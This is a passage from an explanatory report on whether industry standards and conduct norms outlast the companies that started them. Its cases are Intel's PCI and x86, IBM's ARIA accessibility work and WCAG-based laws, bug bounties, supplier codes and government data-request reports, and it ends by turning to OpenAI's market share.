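The Chinese manufacturer Lenovo took over IBM's PC business in May 2005. Within a year its advertising hardly mentioned IBM, and none of its four television commercials during the 2006 Winter Olympics named the company.

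### The holes in the case

For almost a decade after IBM abandoned the PC/AT, no company could redefine the PC, yet Haigh argues that the platform advanced most dramatically in this period. By 1996 a high-end PC had about 100 times the processing power of the original 1984 PC/AT. Specialist firms each made one component, and companies that assembled PCs could order almost every part from a catalogue. Manufacturers could improve a part on their own as long as it still fitted the others.

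The metal case was the hardest part of the PC to change because one company usually made it and another made the motherboard, the main circuit board inside. The board had to line up with the case's mounting holes, and its slots and keyboard connector with the openings at the back. The power supply took up the right rear corner, and the expansion cards determined the height of the case. PCs therefore stayed bulky while other desktop computers shrank.

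The openings at the back of the case also affected the electronics. Manufacturers could have built graphics, sound and networking into the motherboard, but they rarely did, because the standard case had no holes for the sockets. They did build in the disk controllers, whose cables ran inside the box. Haigh points out that software can imitate an old processor feature for as long as anyone needs it, but it can't make up for a missing hole in the case. The choices IBM's designers made for the PC/AT in 1984 still constrained PC makers ten years later, when IBM had no power to change them.

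Intel removed the constraint in 1996 with a new motherboard format called ATX. It rearranged the board, the power connections and the case, and left a large opening at the back for whatever sockets a manufacturer wanted. Intel could do this because it had become the main supplier of both processors and other motherboard chips. Haigh describes it as the first company since IBM with the power to introduce a new format. People then began to say "PC" or "Wintel", after Windows and Intel, instead of "IBM PC Compatible".

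The PC's parts changed over time, but each generation stayed compatible enough with the one before for old software to keep working. Haigh wrote in 2012 that no detail of IBM's original PC remained unchanged, except perhaps a row of pins for a speaker that beeps. Yet he had also started a 1999 PC from a 1982 disk.

### How Intel took over the bus

Intel began to take control of the PC's design through its bus. In 1992 VESA was about to announce VL-Bus, a faster slot for graphics cards, and its members expected Intel's support. According to Smith's *The Sneaky Standard*, Intel wrote two weeks before the planned announcement that supporting VL-Bus was no longer in its interest. Intel backed its own design, PCI, and gathered supporters including IBM and Compaq.

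PCI had technical advantages over VL-Bus, which depended closely on one Intel processor, the 486, and did not carry over to its successor, the Pentium. PCI separated the slots from the processor, so the same cards could work with several generations of computers, and even in machines without an Intel processor. Smith also stresses Intel's commercial power. Its chips were on millions of motherboards, and a standard it refused to support was unlikely to succeed. Leonard Tsai, who says he worked on VL-Bus, commented under Smith's article that it left out much of the background.

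Intel let competitors use PCI, and an industry group, PCI-SIG, took charge of the specification. William Huber, another commenter, recalls that IBM claimed patents covering PCI and asked 3Com, then his employer, to pay for every network card it shipped. If he is right, IBM may have earned from PCI some of the royalties it had hoped to earn from the Micro Channel, without controlling the design.

Around 2000, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard developed PCI-X, a faster version of PCI for servers. It fell out of use, probably because Intel backed a different successor to PCI, PCI Express. PCI Express remains the standard way to connect graphics cards and fast storage to a PC's processor.

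### Has Intel's own decline weakened its hold?

Intel is now losing market share itself, mostly to AMD, whose processors run the same software. Intel's share of shipments of such processors for PCs and servers fell from 75.8% to 69.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the first time it had been below 70% since 1995 (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*). Lilly (2026), in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*, reports that on a broader count, which includes chips for games consoles and other devices, Intel's share rose slightly in the third quarter, from 65.9% to 66.1%, while AMD's share of server processors reached 35.5%.

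These counts cover only processors that use x86, the set of basic instructions Intel introduced in 1978. They exclude chips based on a rival instruction set from the British company Arm, which Apple uses in its Macs and Amazon in its data centres, so Intel's share of all computer processors is smaller than its share of x86 chips. But Intel still sells about two-thirds of x86 chips, so its position is closer to IBM's in the mid-1980s than to IBM's in 2004.

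Intel's control of PCI Express has changed little because Intel was already sharing it when it was dominant. PCI-SIG had 1,000 member companies by November 2024, and any of them can run for its board. In 2024 the board had representatives from nine companies, including Intel, AMD, Arm, Nvidia and IBM, according to Wikiwand's *PCI-SIG*. Al Yanes, PCI-SIG's president since 2003, is an IBM engineer, according to his presentation *PCIe Technology in AI/ML* (Yanes, 2025). IBM thus has a senior role in the body that maintains the PC's main bus, two decades after it stopped making PCs.

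Intel now influences PCI Express largely through the people who write it. One of its senior engineers, Debendra Das Sharma, sits on the PCI-SIG board and has been a lead contributor to the specification since it began, according to Storage Developer Conference's *Debendra Das Sharma*. PCI-SIG released version 7.0 in June 2025 and plans version 8.0 for 2028, both compatible with earlier versions. This work has continued despite Intel's weaker sales, but Intel no longer decides when customers get a new version. AMD's desktop processors supported version 4.0 in 2019, almost two years before Intel's did.

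USB, the common connector for phones, keyboards and other devices, is also a shared standard. Intel did much of the early work on it. In 2019, before its market share fell to its present level, Intel also gave up exclusive control of Thunderbolt, its own faster connection, by contributing the specification to the group behind USB. That specification became the basis of USB4, which AMD's computers can use as well.

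Intel had the most to lose over the instruction set, because it had long written most of x86 itself. But even when it was dominant, it did not always get its way. In the early 2000s it promoted an incompatible design, Itanium, for 64-bit computing, while AMD extended x86 to 64 bits and kept old programs running. Customers preferred AMD's approach, which Intel adopted in 2004, much as they had preferred the old PC bus to the Micro Channel.

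In October 2024 Intel and AMD founded the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group to agree on new features. Its founding members include Dell, Google, Lenovo and Microsoft, and Intel (2024) said the aim was a more unified set of instructions. Intel had been planning to simplify x86 on its own with a version called x86S that would remove old operating modes. It dropped the plan after announcing the group, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel terminates x86S initiative*.

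By its first anniversary, the group had agreed on several additions to x86, including a way to detect memory errors that attackers exploit (AMD, 2025). In June 2026 it published instructions that speed up the matrix multiplication used in AI models. In the past, Intel would probably have published such instructions alone, and AMD would have copied them later. In *Intel and AMD unveil ACE in x86 counteroffensive against Arm*, Chen (2026) interprets the joint release as a response to Arm, so competition from outside x86 may explain Intel's new willingness to share just as well as AMD's gains do.

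Intel still has some control over x86. In August 2026 it published the ninth revision of the specification for its Advanced Performance Extensions, a large addition to x86 that it writes itself (Intel, 2026). The document states that Intel keeps ownership of the intellectual property and may change the specification at any time. But the extensions are unlikely to become a standard part of x86 unless AMD supports them too, because AMD now makes about a third of x86 processors and software companies want programs that run on every PC.

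## How did IBM's work on web accessibility fare once others took it over?

IBM lost its lead in personal computers, but it never had one in web browsers. In 2005, the year it sold its PC business, some of its engineers were working on markup to help blind people use scripted web pages. The W3C turned that work into a standard called ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), which all the major browsers now support. IBM's browser share was negligible throughout, so changes in its influence over ARIA must have had other causes. The case is therefore a useful test of how much influence depends on taking part in the work.

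The general rules for accessible websites came from the W3C, not from a market leader. The W3C launched its Web Accessibility Initiative in April 1997, after a meeting at the White House. According to The History of the Web, 38 sets of guidelines were in circulation, and the Trace Center at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had combined them into one document. The W3C based its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) on that document and published them in May 1999.

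Those guidelines required pages to work for people who had turned scripts off. This was reasonable while few sites used JavaScript, but *Roadmap for Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA Roadmap)* (Schwerdtfeger, 2006) cited a survey that found more than half of all sites using it. IBM's engineers wanted to make the scripts themselves accessible.

### What a screen reader needs to know

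A screen reader is a program that speaks the contents of a screen aloud. It can recognise a link or a form field because HTML, the markup language of web pages, has a specific element for each. HTML had no element for a pop-up menu or a row of tabs, so developers built these from general-purpose elements and made them work with scripts. Many also built their own versions of controls that HTML did have, such as checkboxes, to get the look they wanted:

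```
<span onclick="toggle()">Gift wrap</span>
```

A style sheet can draw a ticked box beside these words, but a screen reader will say only "Gift wrap". A blind customer has no way of knowing that this is a checkbox, or that someone has already ticked it. ARIA supplies the missing information:

```
<span role="checkbox" aria-checked="true" tabindex="0"
  onclick="toggle()" onkeydown="toggleOnSpace(event)">Gift wrap</span>
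```

The role attribute identifies the kind of control, and aria-checked gives its current state. The tabindex attribute lets people reach it with the Tab key. The browser passes the role and state to the operating system's accessibility interface, where the screen reader reads them and announces something like "Gift wrap, checkbox, checked". If the customer unticks the box, the page's script must also change aria-checked to "false", or the screen reader will keep announcing the box as checked.

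Earlier screen readers had to guess what the items on a screen were. W3C's *WAI-ARIA 1.0 User Agent Implementation Guide* (2010) gives the example of a row of labels near the top of a window, which might be a menu. The guesses were sometimes wrong, and screen readers needed an update whenever the program they were reading changed.

ARIA works only if web developers write the attributes, browsers pass them on and screen readers use them. IBM made neither a leading browser nor a leading screen reader, so it needed the cooperation of companies that did.

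### From an IBM project to a W3C standard

Becky Gibson, one of the three IBM engineers who started the project, described how it began in Evinced's *(Part 1) In conversation with Becky Gibson, ARIA MVP*. IBM had begun to require accessible products in the early 2000s, and Gibson joined an accessibility group there in 2004. Richard Schwerdtfeger suggested adding descriptive attributes to HTML, and Aaron Leventhal was already working on accessibility in Firefox. They called the project DHTML accessibility, after "dynamic HTML", a term for scripted pages. Gibson and Schwerdtfeger presented it at an academic conference in October 2005.

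In *DHTML Accessibility*, another paper on the project, Schwerdtfeger and Gibson listed what desktop programs reported to screen readers and checked how much of it HTML could supply. HTML could supply a control's state only for form fields. Their sample checkbox, for adding a fruit basket to an order, worked much like the one above, but its attributes were named x2:role and waistate:checked.

IBM's contribution to ARIA was to combine parts developed elsewhere with a list of states and to get the result working in a real browser. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had already extended tabindex so that scripts could move the keyboard focus to any element, and Firefox copied the extension. The role attribute came from a W3C group that was designing a new version of HTML. CWI, a Dutch research institute, later claimed some credit for ARIA because one of its researchers had worked on that attribute.

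That browser was Firefox, which had far fewer users than Internet Explorer. Its code was open source because of a decision Netscape made in 1998, so Leventhal could work on the feature without relying on a rival to build it. IBM also worked with GW Micro, a screen-reader company, to support the new attributes. In *Real World Web Accessibility With WAI-ARIA*, Gibson reported in 2009 that Firefox had been the first browser to support ARIA, that Internet Explorer 8 now did too, and that support was in development for Opera and Safari. Dojo, a free library of ready-made controls, included ARIA, so developers who used it did not have to write the attributes themselves.

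Schwerdtfeger persuaded IBM to give the work to the W3C, whose working group renamed it ARIA. The W3C published the roadmap in September 2006, with Schwerdtfeger as its principal author. It proposed involving browser and screen-reader makers from the start. Gibson joined the group revising WCAG and wrote some of the techniques published with version 2.0, which no longer discouraged JavaScript. IBM staff therefore contributed to both the markup and the guidelines that made it useful.

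ARIA was slow to become a standard. In 2009 Gibson expected it to reach the W3C's candidate stage by the end of the year, but the W3C did not publish the finished standard until March 2014. In the W3C's announcement (W3C, 2014), Microsoft said it could not have offered the same accessibility in Office Online without ARIA, and IBM said it used ARIA in hundreds of products and services.

### Who edited ARIA

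The W3C names the editors of each document and usually their employers. These lists give a rough measure of who did the work, but a poorer one of who influenced the decisions, because editors write up what a working group has agreed.

| Document | Editors' employers | Editors from IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, September 2006 | IBM, University of Illinois | 1 of 2 |
| ARIA 1.0 draft, May 2008 | IBM, SAS, UB Access, W3C | 1 of 4 |
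| ARIA 1.0 draft, December 2008 | Apple, IBM, Society for Technical Communication, UB Access, W3C | 1 of 5 |
| ARIA 1.0 draft, September 2010 | Apple, W3C | 0 of 2 |
| ARIA 1.0, March 2014 | Apple, W3C | 0 of 2 |
| ARIA 1.1, December 2017 | Igalia, Spec-Ops, W3C, and earlier Apple and IBM | 1 of 5, until October 2017 |
| ARIA 1.2, June 2023 | Adobe, IBM, Igalia, W3C | 1 of 4 |
| ARIA 1.3 draft, January 2024 | Adobe, krautzource | 0 of 2 |

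IBM never had more than one editor at a time on the main WAI-ARIA text, and its share of the editors first shrank because others joined. IBM's Schwerdtfeger was one of four editors of the May draft of W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) Version 1.0* (2008) and one of five on the December draft, which added James Craig of Apple. He was still an editor in February 2009, but W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.0* (2010) lists him among the previous editors. Craig and the W3C's Michael Cooper were still editors of the finished 2014 standard.

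In 2010 IBM no longer had an editor on the main text, but Andi Snow-Weaver of IBM was co-editing the implementation guide for browser makers, which Leventhal had edited until January 2009. In September 2010 the W3C made the guide binding on any browser that claimed to conform to ARIA. Snow-Weaver stopped editing in December 2012, according to the list of former editors in W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a related standard. Both of that document's current editors are independent experts.

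Schwerdtfeger returned as an editor of W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.1* (2017) but stopped editing it two months before publication. That document lists Schwerdtfeger's employer as IBM, but later ones list Knowbility, an accessibility non-profit, so a count based only on recent lists would miss IBM's contribution. Carolyn MacLeod of IBM was an editor of W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2* (2023), which the group dedicated to MacLeod's memory. No current editor of W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2024), the first draft of that version, came from IBM.

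No single company took IBM's place. Apple supplied an editor until 2016, and Adobe and Igalia, a software consultancy that works on browsers, supplied editors after that. James Nurthen edited ARIA while at Adobe. He now works for Evinced, an accessibility company, and is still an editor and a chair of the working group. Eric Rescorla likewise kept working on TLS as he changed employers.

In June 2026, W3C's *WG Revision* (2026) named Google, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla, UsableNet "and others" as the organisations driving version 1.3. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications Working Group* still lists IBM among 35 member organisations, but several IBM employees appear on W3C's list of former participants.

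IBM went from leading the work to being one member among many, while its browser share stayed close to zero. The number of people it assigned therefore explains the change better than market share could. Leiponen's study of mobile standards also linked influence to participation. But this is one case, and IBM was rich enough to pay engineers to work on a standard for a decade.

As with JavaScript, browser makers can block a new feature by not supporting it. In June 2026 a W3C review group discussed ARIA Notify, a new feature that lets a page have a message spoken to the user. One reviewer had checked the browser makers' positions and found no controversy, and another recalled no pushback. IBM might have found it much harder to get ARIA started if Firefox had not been open to outsiders in 2005.

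Much of IBM's original design is still in use. ARIA 1.2 calls the information that browsers supply to screen readers a "contract", the term Schwerdtfeger used in 2006. The W3C expects HTML to gain its own versions of many controls and advises developers to use those when they exist. Browsers will still need to support ARIA, because older pages depend on it.

IBM has received some recognition, though the standard's name does not include the company's. Two IBM executives said in the 2014 announcement that the company had introduced the technology to the W3C. Since then, much of the credit has gone to individuals, such as MacLeod in the dedication and Gibson in the title of Evinced's interview.

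### How accessibility became law

Accessibility laws generally rely on WCAG rather than ARIA. Since version 2.0 (2008), WCAG has required pages to give software such as screen readers the name, role and value of each control. ARIA is the usual way to do this for scripted controls. In 2014, Schwerdtfeger called ARIA "essential in meeting WCAG2-based government accessibility requirements". IBM sells software to governments, so it probably had a commercial reason to develop ARIA as well as a social one.

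WCAG has three levels of strictness, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually require AA, which includes everything in A. The main American and European laws cite different versions:

| Law | Who must comply | WCAG version | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 (US) | Federal agencies | 2.0, Level AA | January 2018 |
| Title II rule (US) | State and local governments with 50,000 or more people | 2.1, Level AA | 26 April 2027 |
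| Title II rule (US) | Smaller governments, and special districts of any size | 2.1, Level AA | 26 April 2028 |
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses that sell covered products and services in the EU | None named in the Act, but 2.1, Level AA, through a European standard | 28 June 2025 |

Congress strengthened Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act in August 1998, before the first version of WCAG was finished. The US Access Board, which writes the technical standards for Section 508, adopted WCAG 2.0 in January 2017 and gave agencies a year to comply.

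The rule for state and local governments took much longer. According to the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the department first asked for comments in 2010, on a plan that also covered private businesses. It withdrew its proposals in 2017 and reopened only the one for governments in 2023. The final rule, issued in April 2024 under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act, set deadlines in April 2026 and April 2027.

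On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department moved both deadlines back by about a year. University associations had asked for a delay or more guidance. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy had argued that the department underestimated the cost to small governments, and had asked it to exempt some of them or allow more time.

The requirements may change again. AASA's *DOJ Delays Website Accessibility Compliance for 1 Year* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is considering a new rule that could alter them for schools. The National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (NACo, 2026) says the department also plans to look for ways to lower the cost of compliance. The new dates still stood as of November, and Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*,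 warned that the extra year had become a tight timeline.

The European Accessibility Act covers services such as online shopping, consumer banking and e-books. It took effect on 28 June 2025, although service contracts signed before then can run unchanged for up to five years. The Act sets general requirements and names no version of WCAG. In practice, companies use a European standard, EN 301 549, whose 2021 edition includes WCAG 2.1 at Level AA.

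The W3C still revises WCAG, but the American rule for state and local governments cites the June 2018 version. WCAG 2.2, published in 2023, therefore did not change what those governments must do. WCAG 3 is years from completion, according to W3C's *What We're Working On* (2026).

### Do websites follow the guidelines?

Most popular home pages do not meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Each year WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, runs an automatic checker on the home pages of a million popular websites. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the checker found at least one WCAG failure on 95.9% of them in 2026. The rate was 97.8% in 2019 and 94.8% in 2025. Ott thinks a statistician would probably attribute the latest rise to normal variation. The true failure rate is higher because the checker cannot detect every problem. For example,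 it can find a picture with no description but may miss a description that is wrong.

The number of errors per page changed more clearly, rising from 51 to 56.1, and WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* concludes that the web is less accessible than it was a year ago. According to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*, the average home page had 1,437 elements, 22.5% more than a year earlier, while errors rose by 10.1%. Developers therefore made slightly fewer errors per element, but a blind visitor still met more obstacles on each page.

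Limited legal coverage may explain part of the poor result. The American rules that name a version of WCAG apply to government bodies, and most of the million sites are not government sites. The European Act covers many private companies, but it had been in effect for only about eight months when WebAIM ran its scan in February 2026 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026).

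Orosa, in *94.8% of Home Pages Fail WCAG*, reports a strong correlation between ARIA use and errors in WebAIM's 2025 survey, where pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors and pages without it averaged 27. This does not show that ARIA causes the errors. Six common problems, led by low-contrast text and missing picture descriptions, made up 96% of all the errors found, and adding ARIA does not lower the contrast of a page's text. Complex pages probably have more ARIA and more errors of every kind.

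Developers can still do harm by misusing ARIA. Its attributes change what a screen reader announces, but not how a control behaves. If a developer gives a list of links the role "menu" without writing scripts for the arrow keys, a blind user will hear that it is a menu and then find that the keys do nothing. Gibson complains that some developers expect ARIA to provide complete keyboard support by magic. To help checking tools catch such mistakes, W3C maintains a separate standard, *ARIA in HTML*, with rules for using ARIA attributes on HTML elements. For an ordinary checkbox, the simplest solution is HTML's own, which works with the keyboard and needs no ARIA.

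## Do company rules of conduct last when nothing technical requires them?

Rival browser makers had to support SSL because online shops' payment pages relied on it, but no technical requirement makes companies keep following a conduct norm. A company can stop paying for reports of security flaws, or stop inspecting its suppliers' factories, and its customers may not notice for years. Older conduct norms like these are therefore a better guide than SSL or the PC bus to the future of system cards and other AI safety documents.

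| Practice | Who started it | Position at the time | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying outsiders who report security flaws | Netscape, 1995 | More than 80% of browser use | 3.4% in August 2002 |
| Code of conduct for suppliers | Levi Strauss, 1991 | Leading maker of jeans, with sales still rising | Sales fell from $7.1 billion in 1996 to $4.1 billion in 2003 |
| Report on government demands for user data | Google, 2010 | About 90% of web searches worldwide | Still the leader |

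Google's reports show how much control a company keeps over a norm while it is still strong, but not what happens to the norm after the company declines, because Google has not lost its lead.

### Paying outsiders to find security flaws

Netscape announced its "Bugs Bounty" on 10 October 1995, together with a test version of Navigator 2.0. The rules survive in *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a mailing-list post whose anonymous writer copied them to mock them. The first person to report a severe security flaw, as Netscape defined severe, would get $1,000. People who reported lesser security flaws would get an item from the company's shop, and those who found other serious bugs would enter a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. The contest was due to end when the finished browser shipped, but Netscape was still offering $1,000 in 1997, when it refused to pay a Danish company more than that for a flaw.

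Before Netscape's bounty, the software company Hunter & Ready had offered a Volkswagen Beetle in 1983 to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, according to *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of bug bounties (Fisher, 2021). Neither offer started a trend. Katie Moussouris, who later set up Microsoft's bounties, told Lawfare that Netscape's was the only notable one before 2010.

Software makers had little reason to copy Netscape and pay for flaws while researchers reported them for free, and some sent those researchers lawyers' letters. Security firms such as iDefense, and later the Zero Day Initiative, bought flaws from researchers and reported them to the makers. iDefense also gave its own customers early warning. Payment for flaws therefore continued while Netscape was collapsing, but it came mostly from intermediaries that did not write the software.

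The Mozilla Foundation, a descendant of Netscape, was the first browser maker to revive the practice. The foundation began in 2003 with start-up support from America Online's Netscape division, and a year later it offered $500 for each critical flaw reported. A Linux company and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth supplied the first money for these rewards. Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) calls the foundation heir to Netscape's "great legacy and tradition", but does not mention the 1995 contest.

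Researchers were also becoming less willing to work for free. Charlie Miller prepared two attacks on Apple's Safari browser for a hacking contest, then learned that the rules allowed only one win per person. He kept the second attack secret and won with it a year later, leaving Safari users exposed in the meantime. Miller and two colleagues later launched a protest called "No More Free Bugs".

Google began paying rewards for Chromium security bugs in January 2010. In the Chromium Blog post *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010), Chris Evans of Google's Chrome team acknowledged that the idea was not new, praised Mozilla and adopted its base reward of $500, with $1,337 for the best finds. Goodin (2010) reported in The Register that Mozilla raised its reward to $3,000 that July and Google raised its own to $3,133.70 two days later. Google was bidding up rewards as a challenger,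 since Chrome was still a small browser.

Other firms began paying outsiders to report flaws once they saw how many outsiders could find. In *Uprising in the Valley* (Fisher, 2021), Alex Rice recalls that Facebook paid for 52 professional security tests in a year and found about 80 flaws. When it opened a bounty on a Friday in 2011, it had some 300 confirmed flaws by Monday morning. Microsoft was harder to persuade. One of its executives had said publicly in 2008 that the company would never pay for flaws while he worked there, and Google began rewarding people for Windows flaws itself because attacks on Chrome used them. Microsoft started its own programme in 2013.

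Netscape shaped none of this later growth. Evans names it as a forerunner, but adds that Google's talks on bug bounties began with Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who paid readers for finding errors in his books. Platforms that run programmes for other companies, led by HackerOne and Bugcrowd, now have the most say over daily practice. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, reports that these platforms structure most bounty work and describes the hackers as gig workers who carry much of the risk. By 2023 the two largest platforms hosted about 3,300 programmes.

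The practice is common among large companies but often limited. *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way*, published by this week in security, reports a survey of the 100 largest American companies by revenue. It found that 65% had a disclosure policy or a bounty, while 30% offered no clear way to report a flaw. Of the bounties, 47% paid nothing. An unpaid programme can still get a flaw fixed, but it lacks the payment that set Netscape's offer apart from an email address.

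Companies now face legal pressure to accept reports of security flaws. In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig found that half of the 40 companies in Germany's DAX share index had a public way to report flaws in 2023, and 37 had one by January 2025. The researchers could not rule out that their own letters in 2023 had prompted some of the change. Only eight companies answered their questionnaires. Two of them gave legal compliance as a motive, and one of those named two new EU security laws. From December 2027, one of these laws, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of digital products to have a policy for receiving reports, but it will not require them to pay for reports.

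Companies pay bug bounties voluntarily, so they can cut them when costs rise. Google paid a record $17 million or more to over 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. AI tools have since flooded companies with reports, many of them wrong. From June 2026, Apple limited how many reports each researcher may have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). On 1 October Google suspended most of its bounty for open-source software until 2027, which it could do without anyone's agreement. It explained that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google's other programmes continue, and SecurityWeek reported that the company expected to pay out more in total in 2026 than in 2025.

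### Codes of conduct for suppliers' factories

Levi Strauss adopted its Global Sourcing and Operating Guidelines in 1991. One part was for assessing the countries where the company might buy clothes. The other, the Terms of Engagement, set rules for individual factories on matters such as child labour, wages and safety. Levi Strauss' *2025 Supplier Code of Conduct Implementation Guidebook* (2025) traces the content to the company's values, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and conventions of the International Labour Organization, so much of it came from outside the company.

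Levi Strauss has received clear recognition for its code, though partly based on its own claims. Its *Global Sourcing & Operating Guidelines* describes the company as the first multinational to have comprehensive rules of this kind. The U.S. Department of Labor also dates the first clothing company's code to 1991, but its footnotes, reprinted in Apparel Search's *Child Labor 2005 Report*, cite Levi Strauss as the source. Michael Kobori, a vice-president at the company, recalls in Reuters Events' *The jeans icon Levi Strauss is also a pioneer* that competitors laughed because they expected Levi Strauss to lose many of its suppliers over the code.

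The Department of Labor questioned 48 of the largest American clothing makers and retailers for a 1996 study. Of the 42 that gave usable answers, 36 had their own policy against child labour, and most companies' codes were only two or three years old. The department lists pressure from unions, the media, consumer groups, shareholders and competitors among the reasons companies adopted them. Companies may also have hoped to avoid government regulation. ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre, says that firms had treated the business ethics programmes of the 1980s as a way to deter it.

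Some buyers then wrote the codes' ban on child labour into purchase orders or letters of credit, so a factory had to accept it to get the order. This pressure worked regardless of Levi Strauss's sales, and the codes kept spreading while those sales fell by more than 40%.

Rivals were less willing to follow the other half of the guidelines. In 1993 Levi Strauss decided to withdraw most of its production from China over human rights. Most competitors stayed, and in 1998, with its sales falling, Levi Strauss reversed the decision. Rivals may have copied only the rules for suppliers because sending out a list costs far less than leaving a country.

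By then other organisations were writing codes that several companies shared. In the late 1990s the Fair Labor Association grew out of a group that the White House had convened, and British companies, unions and charities founded the Ethical Trading Initiative. The Initiative's code calls for a living wage, enough to meet a worker's basic needs. It suspended Levi Strauss, the originator of supplier codes, for refusing to adopt that clause.

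Levi Strauss kept revising its rules. Trellis reported that the company planned to rewrite its Terms of Engagement around workers' welfare, after consulting unions, charities and other manufacturers, and to start applying the new terms in May 2012. The company later paid for health and other programmes at some suppliers. But its 2025 code is still recognisably a list of factory rules, with four grades of violation. A proposed supplier that employs anyone under 15 gets no orders, while an existing supplier can usually keep its contract if it corrects the problem immediately.

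A company can have such a code without its suppliers' factories improving. Nike introduced one in 1992, and in 2007 Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause published a study of the company's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers they could follow over time had stayed the same or got worse. Factories improved considerably where Nike also helped them to schedule work and raise quality, which suggests that inspection alone did not deal with the causes of long hours and low pay. The data may miss problems that managers hid from Nike's auditors.

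Niklas Egels-Zandén interviewed workers at nine Chinese toy suppliers in 2004 without warning their employers. All nine suppliers broke some of their Western customers' rules, more than two-thirds broke most of them, and managers had learned to deceive inspectors. When Egels-Zandén returned to four of the factories in 2009, they complied with most of the rules. Four factories are too few to show a trend, but they show that suppliers can come to follow rules they once broke. Levi Strauss now lists falsified records among the most serious supplier violations, alongside forced labour.

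The Department of Labor's study describes a harsher example from Bangladesh, where threats of boycotts and cancelled orders in the mid-1990s led garment factories to dismiss thousands of children without arranging schooling or support for them. The factories were obeying the rule, but the department warned that sudden dismissals could endanger the children.

The codes' worst failure also happened in Bangladesh, where the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Inspectors had audited two of the factories inside it against a European business group's code, which did not cover the strength of the building. Afterwards unions and over 200 brands, but not Levi Strauss, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a binding contract under which independent engineers inspected factories.

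Governments have since turned parts of the practice into law. France has required its largest companies to watch for abuses in their supply chains since 2017, and Germany passed a similar law that took effect in 2023. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 but agreed in December 2025 to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Thousands of companies that the original directive would have covered can therefore choose whether to keep their codes.

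### Reports on government demands for data

In April 2010 Google published a map showing how many times each government had asked it for user data or told it to remove content in the second half of 2009. It left out China's figure because Chinese officials treated such demands as state secrets. A few companies later published similar figures, including Twitter in July 2012 and Microsoft in March 2013.

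Most large companies published their first reports on government requests for user data only after a scandal. In June 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that named Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo and Microsoft as sources of data for a surveillance programme. The companies then wanted to show customers how few accounts governments had asked about. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple published their first reports before the end of the year, and Verizon and AT&T followed in early 2014. Google's share of web searches had hardly changed since 2010, so its lead does not explain why the others began reporting when they did.

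The US government limits how much the reports can reveal about national security demands. Under a January 2014 settlement, which Congress largely wrote into law the next year, companies may give the number of these secret demands only in broad bands. A company that received three and one that received 400 can both publish "0–499". Twitter sued to publish exact figures and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in January 2024. A company can therefore publish its report on time twice a year while revealing almost nothing about these demands.

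Companies could also easily stop publishing voluntary reports or keep them short. Twitter published them regularly until July 2022. Elon Musk bought the company that October and later renamed it X. It published only a short blog post in April 2023, and its next full report, in September 2024, was much shorter than the old ones. Amazon did not start until 2015, and its first reports were only a few pages long.

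X still published reports in Europe, where the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to report on their content moderation at least once a year, and the largest every six months. The reports must give the number of orders that platforms receive from EU countries' authorities, including orders to hand over user information. X issued its first such report in November 2023, while its worldwide report was still missing.

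The European Commission has since prescribed a common template, and platforms published their first reports in that format in early 2026. Google has to use the template too, so it has lost control over part of the practice without losing its market. The duty covers only orders from authorities in the EU, so a company could comply fully without publishing anything about demands from the US government.

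## Which AI labs have lost market share, and do rivals still use their formats?

OpenAI is the only AI lab that has led the market, seen rivals copy its practices, and then lost a large part of its lead. ChatGPT still has more users than any other chatbot, so OpenAI is roughly where Netscape was in late 1997, well below its peak but still first. Rivals still accept requests in the format that programs use for OpenAI's models, but fewer have adopted the format OpenAI designed to replace it.

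### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of a chatbot's market share depend on whether the analyst counts people, visits or money. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, counts the people who use each assistant in an app or on the web. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts once, but someone who uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini presumably counts once for each. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall without anyone leaving it. Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that one in five users of AI apps now has more than one, according to data from the research firm Apptopia.

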